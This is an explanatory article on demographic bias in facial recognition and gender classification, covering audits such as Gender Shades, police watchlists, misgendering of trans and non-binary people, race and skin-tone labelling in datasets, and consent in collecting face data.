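Being identified helps a missing person in danger but harms someone the police want to arrest. A wanted man has no grounds to complain about being correctly identified, but if two men wanted for the same offence walk past the same camera, race shouldn't affect which of them goes to court. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that Black offenders had a greater chance of being identified and that this warranted investigation.

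The objection is sound, though the harm is less serious than stopping an innocent person. Because the objection concerns people the cameras miss, the natural remedy is to find more of them. The Cambridge researchers suggested that the force could safely lower its threshold, but the laboratory's figures give little reason to think this would close the gap. When the threshold fell from 55 to 40, Black people's lead over white people stayed at about 3 points, while the false positive rate for Black women against the full list rose from 0.8 to 10.2 per cent. Better cameras or retraining would be more promising, because either could raise the scores of people the software now misses without producing more false matches.

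### Who is on the list and who walks past it

Even an algorithm with identical error rates for every group can produce unequal numbers of false alerts. If strangers match only within their own group, the expected number for a group is

people scanned × list entries from that group × false match rate

Suppose a van scans 100,000 people against a list of 2,000, and a fifth of the people in each set are from group B. If the false match rate is one in 10 million for both groups, and we count only matches within the same group, group B can expect 0.8 false alerts and group A 12.8. If the police then switch to a list of the same size that is half group B, and scan as many people on a street where half the passers-by are from group B, each group can expect 5 false alerts, which is about six times as many as before for group B, with the same software.

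Police watchlists don't reflect the general population. Essex Police's operating procedure (2026) allows them to include custody images, which are taken after arrests, so any group that police arrest more often is likely to have more images available. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force doesn't routinely record the demographic make-up of its lists, because it selects people by crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. Without that record, outsiders can't work out how much of any disparity comes from the list.

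*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that where police send the cameras can also affect marginalised communities disproportionately, even if the technology is unbiased. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, the London politician Zoë Garbett (2026) argues that police there use the cameras disproportionately against Black and other ethnic minority people, and objects that the watchlists include children.

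Most of these problems occurred at the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020 its stores used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting, and it installed the software mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Employees confronted customers over false matches, ordered some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists blames these incidents partly on low-quality photos and poor staff training. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

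## How software assigns gender and whom it gets wrong

Gender classifiers label faces, nearly always as "male" or "female". Researchers call the technique automatic gender recognition and have proposed it for targeted advertising, access control and robots that adapt to the person in front of them. In March 2019, some Berlin ticket machines used it to give women a discount for International Women's Day, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. In published tests, error rates have been highest for darker-skinned women and trans people. Better training data can fix only some of these errors.

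### Why the answer is always male or female

Training begins with photos that people have labelled male or female, usually by looking at the faces. The network turns each photo into a score *z*, which a standard formula converts into two numbers that add up to 1:

p(female) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

p(male) = 1 − p(female)

The loss for a photo is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the photo's label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training reduces the average loss, so the network learns to reproduce the labellers' judgements, which are its only information about anyone's gender.

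The software outputs the class with the higher number. One of the two numbers must be at least 0.5, so the software always gives an answer, even for a shop dummy that the detector has mistaken for a person.

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) analysed ten commercial services and listed a gender classifier for eight, each with exactly two classes. Where a service returned a score for its chosen class, the score never fell below 0.5. Clarifai's software scored a photo of a young woman standing beside a statue as 0.500002 female and 0.49997 male. Three of the eight services returned a label without a score, so developers who used them couldn't tell whether a result was nearly tied or nearly certain.

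Classifiers learn from their training photos which parts of a face to use, and researchers disagree about which parts matter. Scheuerman and colleagues cite an experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues in which skin type and hair length did not predict whether a classifier would be right, but the eyes, lips and cheeks did. Makeup changes all three. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) cites other studies in which hairstyle mattered a great deal. Any regularity in the training photos can become a cue, so if most of the women in them wear makeup, a face without it may count towards "male".

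Individual mistakes rarely fit a simple rule. Clarifai's classifier labelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket as male, with a score of 0.951, although every other service classified her correctly. Microsoft's classifier labelled a bearded trans man as female.

### Gender Shades

NIST found in 2015 that gender classifiers were less accurate for women than for men. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of the ten locations it covered was in Africa or the Caribbean.

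Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They took gender from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers, which mislabelled the following shares of each group.

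| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would mean the share of "female" labels that were wrong. Its figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of each group that was mislabelled.)

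Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the sample and 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. IBM's classifier mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini's (2019) written testimony to the US Congress, reports error rates as high as 47 per cent for women with some of the darker skin types, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The testimony gives the highest rate for lighter-skinned men as .08 per cent, a misprint for 0.8.

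Poor photos clearly weren't the main cause of the gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were sharp and evenly lit and showed a wide range of skin types. Among them, Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 10 per cent.

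The test doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the software's errors. About 97 per cent of the darker-skinned people were from African parliaments and 87 per cent of the lighter-skinned people were from Nordic ones, so the two groups may also have differed in face shape, hairstyle and makeup. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have contained too few faces with the proportions or styles common among the darker-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues found that skin type did not predict errors, which fits this explanation.

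### The re-audit and Amazon's objections

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added two more companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
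| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Microsoft and Face++ removed most of their errors within 15 months, so those errors were not inherent to the task. Microsoft and IBM credited more varied training data, although outsiders couldn't check what else had changed. The researchers had not released their set of portraits, but anyone could have collected the same photos from parliamentary websites and tuned a classifier to them. The error rates also leave out faces the software failed to detect.

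Amazon disputed the result in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a blog post by Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, its cloud business. Wood objected that the researchers had used gender classification to judge face recognition, and *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, accused newspapers of confusing the two. That objection doesn't affect the finding about gender labels.

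Wood also objected that the tested version was out of date because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Amazon tested the new version on 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between groups. An error rate of 31 per cent among 1,000 women would have been obvious, so either the software had improved greatly or Amazon's photos were much easier to classify. The post gives no error rates or source for the photos.

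Buolamwini replied that this made the test impossible to assess, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She also asked how many customers had moved to the new version, since some keep using old versions.

Wood's remaining objection was that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold. The post specifies only one threshold, 99 per cent, which is for matching faces in police work, not for labelling gender. Buolamwini answered that software can be confident and wrong, and that customers often keep the default settings. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Amazon's face matching told the news site Gizmodo that it set no threshold.

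A group of AI researchers then published an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports that they also criticised its two-class gender labels, a problem that neither audit could measure.

### Photos labelled by the people in them

In *Gender Shades*, the researchers decided who counted as a woman. Scheuerman and colleagues instead used 2,450 Instagram photos that people had posted with a hashtag for their own gender, with 350 photos for each of seven hashtags. Every photo was clear and showed a single face at least three-quarters visible. Scheuerman's team ran the photos through five services, but Google's had no gender classifier. The table shows the share of photos that each of the other four mislabelled.

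| | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| #man | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| #transwoman | 9.4% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| #transman | 38.3% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the services mislabelled about 2 per cent of the photos tagged #man and 30 per cent of those tagged #transman. With 350 photos per hashtag, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The 30 per cent figure may not hold for trans men in general, because people who tag a photo #transman may be early in their transition or may want it to be visible, and trans men who use only #man are counted under that hashtag. The table also doesn't break the results down by skin tone, so it can't show whether darker-skinned trans women fare worst.

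Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training data contained a narrower range of men than of women, which made the classifiers more likely to misclassify men who looked unusual. That would explain why every company's classifier made more errors on trans men than on trans women. However, the companies don't publish their training data, and the trans men in the sample may have differed from the trans women in how far they had transitioned.

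Software that labels everyone male or female cannot label a non-binary person correctly, so the researchers did not have to measure the last row. One agender person posted a photo of themselves in a T-shirt that read "not cis", meaning that their gender was not the one assigned to them at birth. Three services labelled the person male and Amazon's labelled them female.

These three hashtags cover 1,050 of the 2,450 photos, so a perfect two-class classifier would score only 57 per cent on the whole set. Amazon's classifier was right for 87 per cent of the photos for which one of its two labels was correct, and for just under 50 per cent of all the photos. An audit that leaves out non-binary people would report only the 87 per cent figure.

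All these results describe products from 2017 to 2019. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and some other companies have since dropped gender labels, so the figures are a poor guide to what a buyer would get today.

### What researchers took gender to be

Commercial classifiers took their two classes from academic research. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined how research papers handled gender. Vice reports that the sample was 58 papers from the previous 30 years. Researchers in the sample treated gender as binary more than 90 per cent of the time and as unchanging more than 70 per cent of the time. In papers specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physical more than 80 per cent of the time.

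These assumptions also affect how researchers measure errors. If a labeller marks a photo of a trans man as female and the software also outputs "female", the test counts the output as correct. A classifier can therefore score close to 100 per cent on such labels while misgendering many trans people.

Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, reviewed 50 papers on gender and face recognition and found that only seven considered trans and non-binary people. The two reviews chose their papers differently, so comparing them can't show how fast the field has changed. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) wrote that most tools and datasets still had only two gender classes. They also cite newer proposals, including one of their own that would let a person's label change over time.

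### Errors that more data can and cannot fix

Imagine 100 people whose photos have the same general look, of whom 97 are women, two are men and one is non-binary. The best possible classifier outputs "female" for all of them and is wrong three times. In general, if p(g | x) is the share of people with gender g among those who look like photo x, no classifier can have an error rate below

average over all photos of [1 − highest p(g | x)]

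More training photos help the software estimate these shares but don't change the shares themselves. In the example, more data would only give stronger evidence that 97 per cent of such people are women. The software would also get the same three people wrong every time they pass a camera.

Even with this floor, most of the errors on darker-skinned women in 2017 were avoidable, as the drop to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft shows. The error on the woman with the ponytail was probably avoidable too, since other companies' software labelled her correctly.

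More varied training data could prevent only some of the errors classifiers make on trans men and women. If the data had included more correctly labelled men with soft jaws or no beard, a classifier could have learned to recognise some of the trans men it missed. But some trans men look much like some women, so a classifier that labels more of these men correctly will also label more of those women male. Developers can choose which group is mislabelled more often, but they can't remove all the errors.

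Other errors can arise whatever the photo shows. When someone comes out as a trans woman, the correct label for her photo changes even if she looks the same. Quaresmini and Zanotti also describe people who reject every gender label, for whom any output is wrong, however many classes the software has.

Clarifai avoided part of the problem by calling its feature "gender appearance" and its classes "masculine" and "feminine". These labels describe how someone looks, which a photo can at least partly support, but a developer who treats "feminine" as "woman" can still misgender the person. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest going further and labelling only visible things, such as a beard or makeup. For example, a cosmetics company that wants to reach people who wear makeup can find them more accurately with a makeup label than with a gender label.

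### Matching a face that has changed

Face matching has no gender classes, so it can't misgender anyone, but it can fail to match a trans person to a stored photo from before their transition (a false negative). Hormones and surgery can alter the face, and people often change their hair and makeup when they transition.

People who work through an app can lose their income when a face check wrongly rejects them. Buolamwini's testimony cites a 2018 news report that Uber had deactivated the accounts of transgender drivers, whose faces the company checked against stored photos, but doesn't give the number of drivers. Buolamwini also says that, as of 2019, nobody had systematic figures on how often identification systems fail trans and non-binary people, so the reported lockouts don't establish how common the problem is.

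Gender classification can also make a database search miss the right person. Buolamwini pointed out in her reply to Amazon that police can use gender to narrow a search. If the software labels a trans man's probe photo as female and the operator searches only women's entries, the search excludes his own entry, and any match is a stranger. Suppose a matcher finds the right entry 99 per cent of the time and a gender filter wrongly excludes 30 per cent of trans men. If the two kinds of error are independent, the search will find only 69 per cent of them.

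To measure or improve matching across a transition, researchers need photos of the same people before and after. Some took them from videos that trans people had posted online about their own hormone therapy. Mahalingam and Ricanek used the best-known collection, the HRT Transgender Dataset, in a 2013 study to test whether the area around the eyes is more reliable for matching than the whole face. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that the collection is no longer available, and that researchers typically gathered such data from social networks without consent.

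Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that audits of face software can harm the people they aim to protect. Face matching can harm trans people both when it fails and when it succeeds. Software that reliably matched photos from before and after a transition would let a trans Uber driver back into her account, but it would also let a stranger connect her with a name and a past that she has kept private.

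A company can solve the driver's problem without building such a matcher by letting her prove her identity another way and then replacing the stored photo. She may have to repeat this while her face is changing, and she needs a way to keep working in the meantime.

### A third class

The most obvious fix is to add "non-binary" as a class. This makes a correct label possible for non-binary people, but the software still has to infer it from a photo, and non-binary people have no particular look.

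A non-binary class would also be small, so false labels could outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are non-binary, and that the software recognises 70 per cent of them but also labels 5 per cent of everyone else non-binary. Out of 10,000 people, it would label 70 correctly as non-binary and 495 wrongly, so about seven out of eight people with the label would be mislabelled. Many of those mislabelled would probably be women with short hair or men wearing makeup.

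Training data is also hard to get. Quaresmini and Zanotti say the existing non-binary datasets are not public because of privacy concerns. They considered generating artificial faces instead, but warn that this could reinforce stereotypes, citing an image generator that tended to give non-binary people purple hair.

### Abstaining when unsure

A classifier could also decline to answer unless its higher number reaches some threshold, such as 0.99. This would have dealt sensibly with the woman beside the statue, but it can make error rates look much lower. IBM counted only results above 99 per cent confidence and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the *Gender Shades* test. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found 17.0 per cent.

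An error rate of this kind is meaningful only alongside the share of people the software did not classify, which can be just as unequal. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. If the software had given an answer only when its confidence was at least 0.99, it would have left far more of the darker-skinned women unclassified. When such software controls a discount, the people it does not classify have to queue for a human, while everyone else is served by the machine.

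Abstention does not prevent confident mistakes. The woman in the leather jacket would pass a threshold of 0.95. Many non-binary people would pass a stricter one, because the score measures how closely a face resembles the photos labelled male or female, not whether either label fits the person.

### Correction by the person

Quaresmini and Zanotti base their design on how people accept a correction when they misgender someone in conversation. The software shows its predicted label and gives the user five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". It uses the user's answer if there is one and otherwise keeps its prediction.

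This is the only one of the three repairs that uses information the photo doesn't contain, and it could bring errors close to zero for people who respond in time. But the published algorithm treats any answer outside the three permitted words as no correction, so a person who types "agender" still gets the predicted label. Someone who reads slowly or uses a screen reader may not manage to answer within the five seconds allowed. The researchers have built a prototype but report no trials with users.

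Correction also requires a screen and a willing user, so it can work in a phone app but not with a camera above a shop door. It happens only after the software has misgendered someone, and trans people interviewed by researchers worried about being misgendered by these systems. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that leaving marginalised people to do the correcting may itself be unjust.

They anticipate that some men would claim to be women to get a benefit, so they rule out any use in which the label decides who gets a service or an advantage. That would exclude the Berlin ticket machines and Giggle, an Australian app for women that used gender recognition to screen its users. Giggle's software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but months later a person reviewed her photo, classed her as a man and blocked her. Tickle sued in 2022. The software was right and the human check introduced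 the error, so adding a reviewer is no substitute for letting users make the final decision about their own label.

The remaining uses are mostly conveniences, such as an online clothes shop that opens on the women's or men's section. Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves raise the objection that software could simply ask people their gender. They accept that their method is slower and less automatic than ordinary gender recognition, but defend it as fairer. Asking is at least as fair, needs no photo, and doesn't begin with a guess that the customer may have to correct. Their only other practical argument is that corrections from consenting users could build a more inclusive training set, but this is useful only to someone who still wants software to guess gender.

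## Race and skin-tone labels in training and test datasets

A test that compares error rates between racial groups needs a racial label for every face. In most datasets, someone assigns these labels by looking at a photo, as with gender labels.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers usually scrape photos from websites or reuse an existing scraped collection. Annotators then pick a race for each face from a short list. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) calls this label "observed race". It may differ from the race that the person pictured ticks on official forms, how they identify privately and the race they think other people see.

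When annotators disagree, researchers often take a majority vote. For the skin-tone dataset in *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) used six annotators and kept only the images on which at least four agreed. With scales of 10 and 36 tones, fewer than 30 per cent of the images passed, so Lu used six tones instead. AI models now do some of the labelling too. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), researchers picked 7 million web images by their captions and had three multimodal models (general AI models that take images as well as text) label each person's race. They kept a label only if all three models agreed with the caption.

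Rules like these make the labels more consistent partly by excluding people who are hard to classify. The remaining faces are mostly of people who look typical of their category, and software tested on them may do worse on everyone else.

The alternative is to ask the people in the photos to describe themselves, or to use a record in which they have already done so. This removes the annotator's guess, but researchers have to reach those people or find such a record.

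### Why datasets disagree about race

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four datasets that label faces as Black, white, Asian or South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset to learn how its faces were labelled, then ran it on the other three. The classifiers reproduced their own dataset's labels for 81 to 93 per cent of faces, but the other datasets' labels for only 72 to 81 per cent.

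Khan and Fu tested whether the classifiers disagreed because each had been trained on too few kinds of face. They split each dataset into three and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers from the same dataset mostly agreed with each other more than classifiers from different datasets did, although they were trained on a third as many photos. This suggests that the race labels in each dataset follow different rules.

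Khan and Fu also collected photos of eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region, and measured how much the four classifiers agreed on them. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| East and South-East Asia | Koreans, 0.96 | Filipinos, 0.47 |
| Europe | Icelanders, 0.94 | Sardinians, 0.49 |
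| Africa | Gambians, 0.89 | Ethiopians, 0.58 |
| South Asia | Bengalis, 0.70 | Baloch, 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photos, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gaps are large. Khan and Fu conclude that each category in the datasets centres on a stereotype. Across the datasets, the classifiers agreed most on faces labelled Black, and the researchers suspect this is because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people. If so, a low error rate for "Black" faces may not hold for Ethiopians.

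High agreement between annotators can be misleading. Two people who labelled the computer-generated portraits in *SynPAIN* scored 0.92 for agreement on race, but an image generator prompted for a person of a given race probably produces a typical-looking one, which would be easier to label.

The same caution applies to a finding in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 19 people 300 computer-generated faces and took the race named in each prompt as the right answer. The participants' labels matched the prompt for 97 per cent of Black faces, 96 per cent of Asian faces and 89 per cent of white faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and labelled Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino.

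Wei and colleagues then examined the embeddings from a classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset with seven racial categories. For each pair of groups *i* and *j*, they calculated

S = d(μᵢ, μⱼ) / √((σᵢ² + σⱼ²)/2)

where d(μᵢ, μⱼ) is the distance between the groups' average embeddings and σ is the spread within a group. The score was between 5.96 and 7.02 for pairs of white, Black and Asian faces. For pairs of Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces it was between 0.11 and 0.48, so those three clusters largely overlap.

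Wei and colleagues consider this a basic limit on inferring race from appearance. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the generators may have drawn the three groups too much alike. The researchers noticed that some models' Indian faces closely resembled their Latino ones. But the FairFace classifier also did much worse on Latino and Indian people in real photos, so the problem is not confined to generated faces. The researchers merged the three groups into "Others", which makes the race labels more reliable but hides any bias that affects only one of the groups.

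Wrong labels can also hide bias between groups that stay separate. Suppose that software fails for 1 per cent of group A and 6 per cent of group B, that the groups are the same size, and that annotators mislabel a fifth of each group as the other. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the software's mistakes, the measured failure rates will be 2 per cent for group A and 5 per cent for group B, so the rate for group B will appear to be two and a half times that for group A instead of six times.

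### What skin-tone scales detect

Some researchers label skin tone instead of race. The usual scale is the Fitzpatrick scale, which was used for *Gender Shades*. It records how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, including whether it burns, which a photo doesn't show. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) reports that the scale began with four types for white people and that dermatologists later added two for brown and darker skin. *The CHROMA FIT Dataset* (2024) points out that, strictly, a trained practitioner has to assign the type in person.

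The Monk scale, developed by the skin-tone researcher Ellis Monk, has ten tones and describes only how skin looks. It separates darker tones more finely, but people apply it inconsistently. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) checked their labels on 1,000 people, 100 for each tone. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8 per cent of the time and were within one tone 88 per cent of the time. Such labels are good enough for comparing light skin with dark skin, but too inconsistent for comparing adjacent tones.

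Annotators disagree about skin tone for several reasons. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to judge the skin as it appeared in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to estimate the tone of skin not exposed to the sun. The study also found that annotators in different parts of the world understood the tones differently, although trained annotators could reliably match Monk's own labels. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found that the order in which annotators see the tones and whether the image includes a face both affect how well they agree.

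Skin-tone labels aren't fully independent of race either. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared people's ratings with measurements from an instrument held to the skin. Raters partly corrected for colour differences between cameras, but race and other factors biased their ratings. The researchers' own scale, based on 2,517 measured faces, gave more accurate and consistent results than the older scales.

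Software can measure colour directly from the pixels. A common formula is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

where L* runs from black (0) to white (100) and b* from blue to yellow. The formula leaves out a*, which runs from green to red. Thong and colleagues therefore measure lightness and add a hue angle, arctan(b*/a*). Take two patches of skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15. Both have an ITA of 45 degrees. If a* is 15 in one and 7 in the other, their hue angles are 45 and 65 degrees, and the researchers class anything over 55 as yellow rather than red.

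Thong and colleagues measured skin hue as well as lightness and found a gap in the data that measuring lightness alone would have missed. In a popular set of celebrity portraits, 47 per cent of the faces were light and red, and 6 per cent were dark and yellow. They also found that classifiers were more likely to label people with redder skin as smiling. These measurements describe skin colour as it appears in the picture, which can differ from the person's actual skin colour. For example, a warm lamp can make anyone's skin look yellower.

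Race labels and skin-tone labels help find different failures. In the kiosk test, skin lightness predicted missed faces better than self-reported race did. But a light-to-dark scale would not reliably show the 200-fold gap in false positives that NIST measured between East Asian and East European women, because many women in both groups have light skin.

### The first benchmarks sorted by race

Researchers created Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) in 2019 by sorting about 40,000 photos of 12,000 people into four racial groups. The dataset made it routine for face recognition researchers to report accuracy separately for each group. Its photos came from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity pictures that Microsoft had scraped from the web, and celebrities aren't typical of the general population. Microsoft withdrew the collection in 2019, but researchers still test on RFW.

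FairFace (2021) used Flickr photos instead. Its seven race categories include Latino and Middle Eastern, and separate East Asian from South-East Asian, but the labels are still annotators' judgements. It has only one photo of most people, so researchers can use it to test detectors and classifiers, but not whether a matcher recognises the same person in different photos.

Neither benchmark solved the shortage of people with very dark skin. When Matias and colleagues ran a skin-tone classifier on well-known face datasets, none of them, including FairFace, had a substantial share of people in the five darkest Monk tones. The exact shares are unreliable, because on one outside test set the classifier came within one tone of the correct tone only 70 per cent of the time.

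### Photos of people who never agreed

Medical researchers have needed informed consent since the Nuremberg code of 1947. *Large image datasets* (2020) argues that computer vision researchers abandoned this principle by gathering photos without people's agreement or even their knowledge. Developers often rely on Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others reuse their pictures. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) criticises developers for treating such a licence as permission for everything. The licence covers only copyright, and the people in public Flickr photos typically didn't take the photos themselves, as *Flickr Africa* (2023) notes.

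IBM relied on Creative Commons licences for Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million Flickr photos that it released in January 2019 to help make face recognition fairer. The dataset described faces by physical measurements instead of race. In March 2019 NBC News reported that people in the photos had not agreed to this use and that photographers had not known about it.

People who are paid for face scans may still not have given informed consent. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards. Some of the contractors said managers had told them to hurry people past the consent form and to present the scan as a game. Google wanted more diverse scans so that face unlocking on its Pixel 4 phone would work for more people. It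 suspended the collection after the report.

### Consent, and what it costs

Casual Conversations, a dataset from Facebook (now Meta), contains videos of people who agreed to take part. The first version has 3,011 participants, all in North America. The second has 5,567, mostly in Asia and Latin America, with none in Africa or Europe. Most participants face the camera indoors, so the videos are a poor test of software used on the street.

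*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Participants sent in photos of themselves for a median payment of 12 times the local minimum wage, and could later withdraw the photos without returning the money. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin type, and could choose several ancestries, according to the paper's supplement.

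These details helped the researchers explain some gaps in accuracy. Three face-matching networks were less accurate for people who use "she", which the researchers traced to more varied hairstyles, in line with the earlier experiments on hair. RetinaFace, a neural face detector, did worse on people who use "he", partly because many of them were bald. The groups with the worst results also differed between products. Among the groups compared, RetinaFace did worst on people of African ancestry with type II skin who use "he", while MTCNN did best on people of the same ancestry and skin type who use "she".

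Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps when they divided people by both ancestry and skin tone than by either alone. This supports recording both, although finer divisions tend to show wider gaps anyway.

FHIBE's full set of labels divides its images into 1,234 groups. The median group has nine images, which may show only one or two people, far too few to measure a low false match rate.

Expanding Sony's dataset would be expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and discarded nearly two-thirds of them, often because of faulty consent or copyright forms. Checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per published image, not counting the time of 25 staff. BUPT-GlobalFace, a training set that researchers assembled without this process, has 2 million images. At the $10.75 Sony paid per image, buying that many would cost $21.5 million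 before any were checked or discarded.

Payment also attracted fraud, so self-reported labels can be wrong too. The researchers removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the sender was not the person shown. They searched online for photos of 400 of the remaining people and found photos of 14, whom they also removed. Suppliers had offered more money for groups hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave senders a reason to lie about who was in the picture.

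People in the remaining images are also closer to the camera and nearer the centre than in scraped images. Many models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so the dataset may understate how often they fail in ordinary use.

### Brazil's own categories

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, August 2026) presents a Brazilian benchmark that combines difficult footage with self-declared labels. The researchers took 547,519 frames from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians and searched for matches among 70,861 official portraits. The politicians had declared their race or colour in election records, using the national census categories: white, Black, *parda*, yellow (mainly people of East Asian descent) and Indigenous. *Parda* is the largest category, with 45.3 per cent of the population. The researchers leave the word untranslated because "mixed-race" describes ancestry,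 whereas *parda* refers to appearance and how others see a person.

These labels have a weakness too, since quotas and campaign funding may influence what a politician declares. The politicians gave this information to election officials, not to face recognition researchers. A university ethics committee approved the project, but its approval is not the same as the individual consent obtained for FHIBE.

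The researchers tested one ArcFace network, which ranked the right portrait first for 99.97 per cent of the easy frames, 98.97 per cent of the medium ones and 19.10 per cent of the hard ones. They had defined hard frames as those that scored low against the person's own portrait, so the low accuracy on those frames is partly a result of how they were selected. In the hard frames, accuracy was highest for white politicians, lower for Black and *parda* politicians, who had similar results, and lowest for yellow and Indigenous politicians.

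Those searches assumed that the person was always in the database. When the researchers allowed for people who weren't, Indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy of any group and yellow politicians the lowest. The most likely reason for the contradiction is a small sample. Indigenous people make up 0.6 per cent of Brazil's population. If the videos matched that share, they would show only about 31 Indigenous people, so bad footage of a few could change the ranking. The benchmark doesn't yet show whether face recognition works better or worse for Indigenous Brazilians.

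### Measuring unfairness with contested categories

Testers can't find a racial gap without sorting people by race, but the sorting can do harm. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a fact about a person's political and social position, not an inherent property, so racial statistics have no stable "ground truth". Software that records race may strengthen the category and the inequality that comes with it. Benthall and Haynes recommend replacing racial labels with groupings that an algorithm finds in data.

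*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) calls replacing racial categories with new groupings a "grave error". It argues that race, though artificial in origin, still shapes how people live, and that users would interpret the new groupings as races anyway. In *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise* (2025), Doh, Höltgen and colleagues object instead to the particular categories in use, which they consider American, ill-suited to Europe and unable to represent people of mixed race.

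The evidence is strong against treating four racial categories as facts about faces, but weaker against measuring by race. The National Physical Laboratory needed labels for ethnicity and sex to show that Cognitec's software produced disproportionately many false positives for Black women. Testers can reduce the harm by choosing a label that fits the failure they are looking for. Measured skin tone suits a test of whether a camera underexposes faces. Observed race suits a study of how guards treat people flagged by software, because guards act on what they see. Self-declared race suits a discrimination complaint brought by people who identify as members of the group. In each case, testers can use the label without building it into the product.

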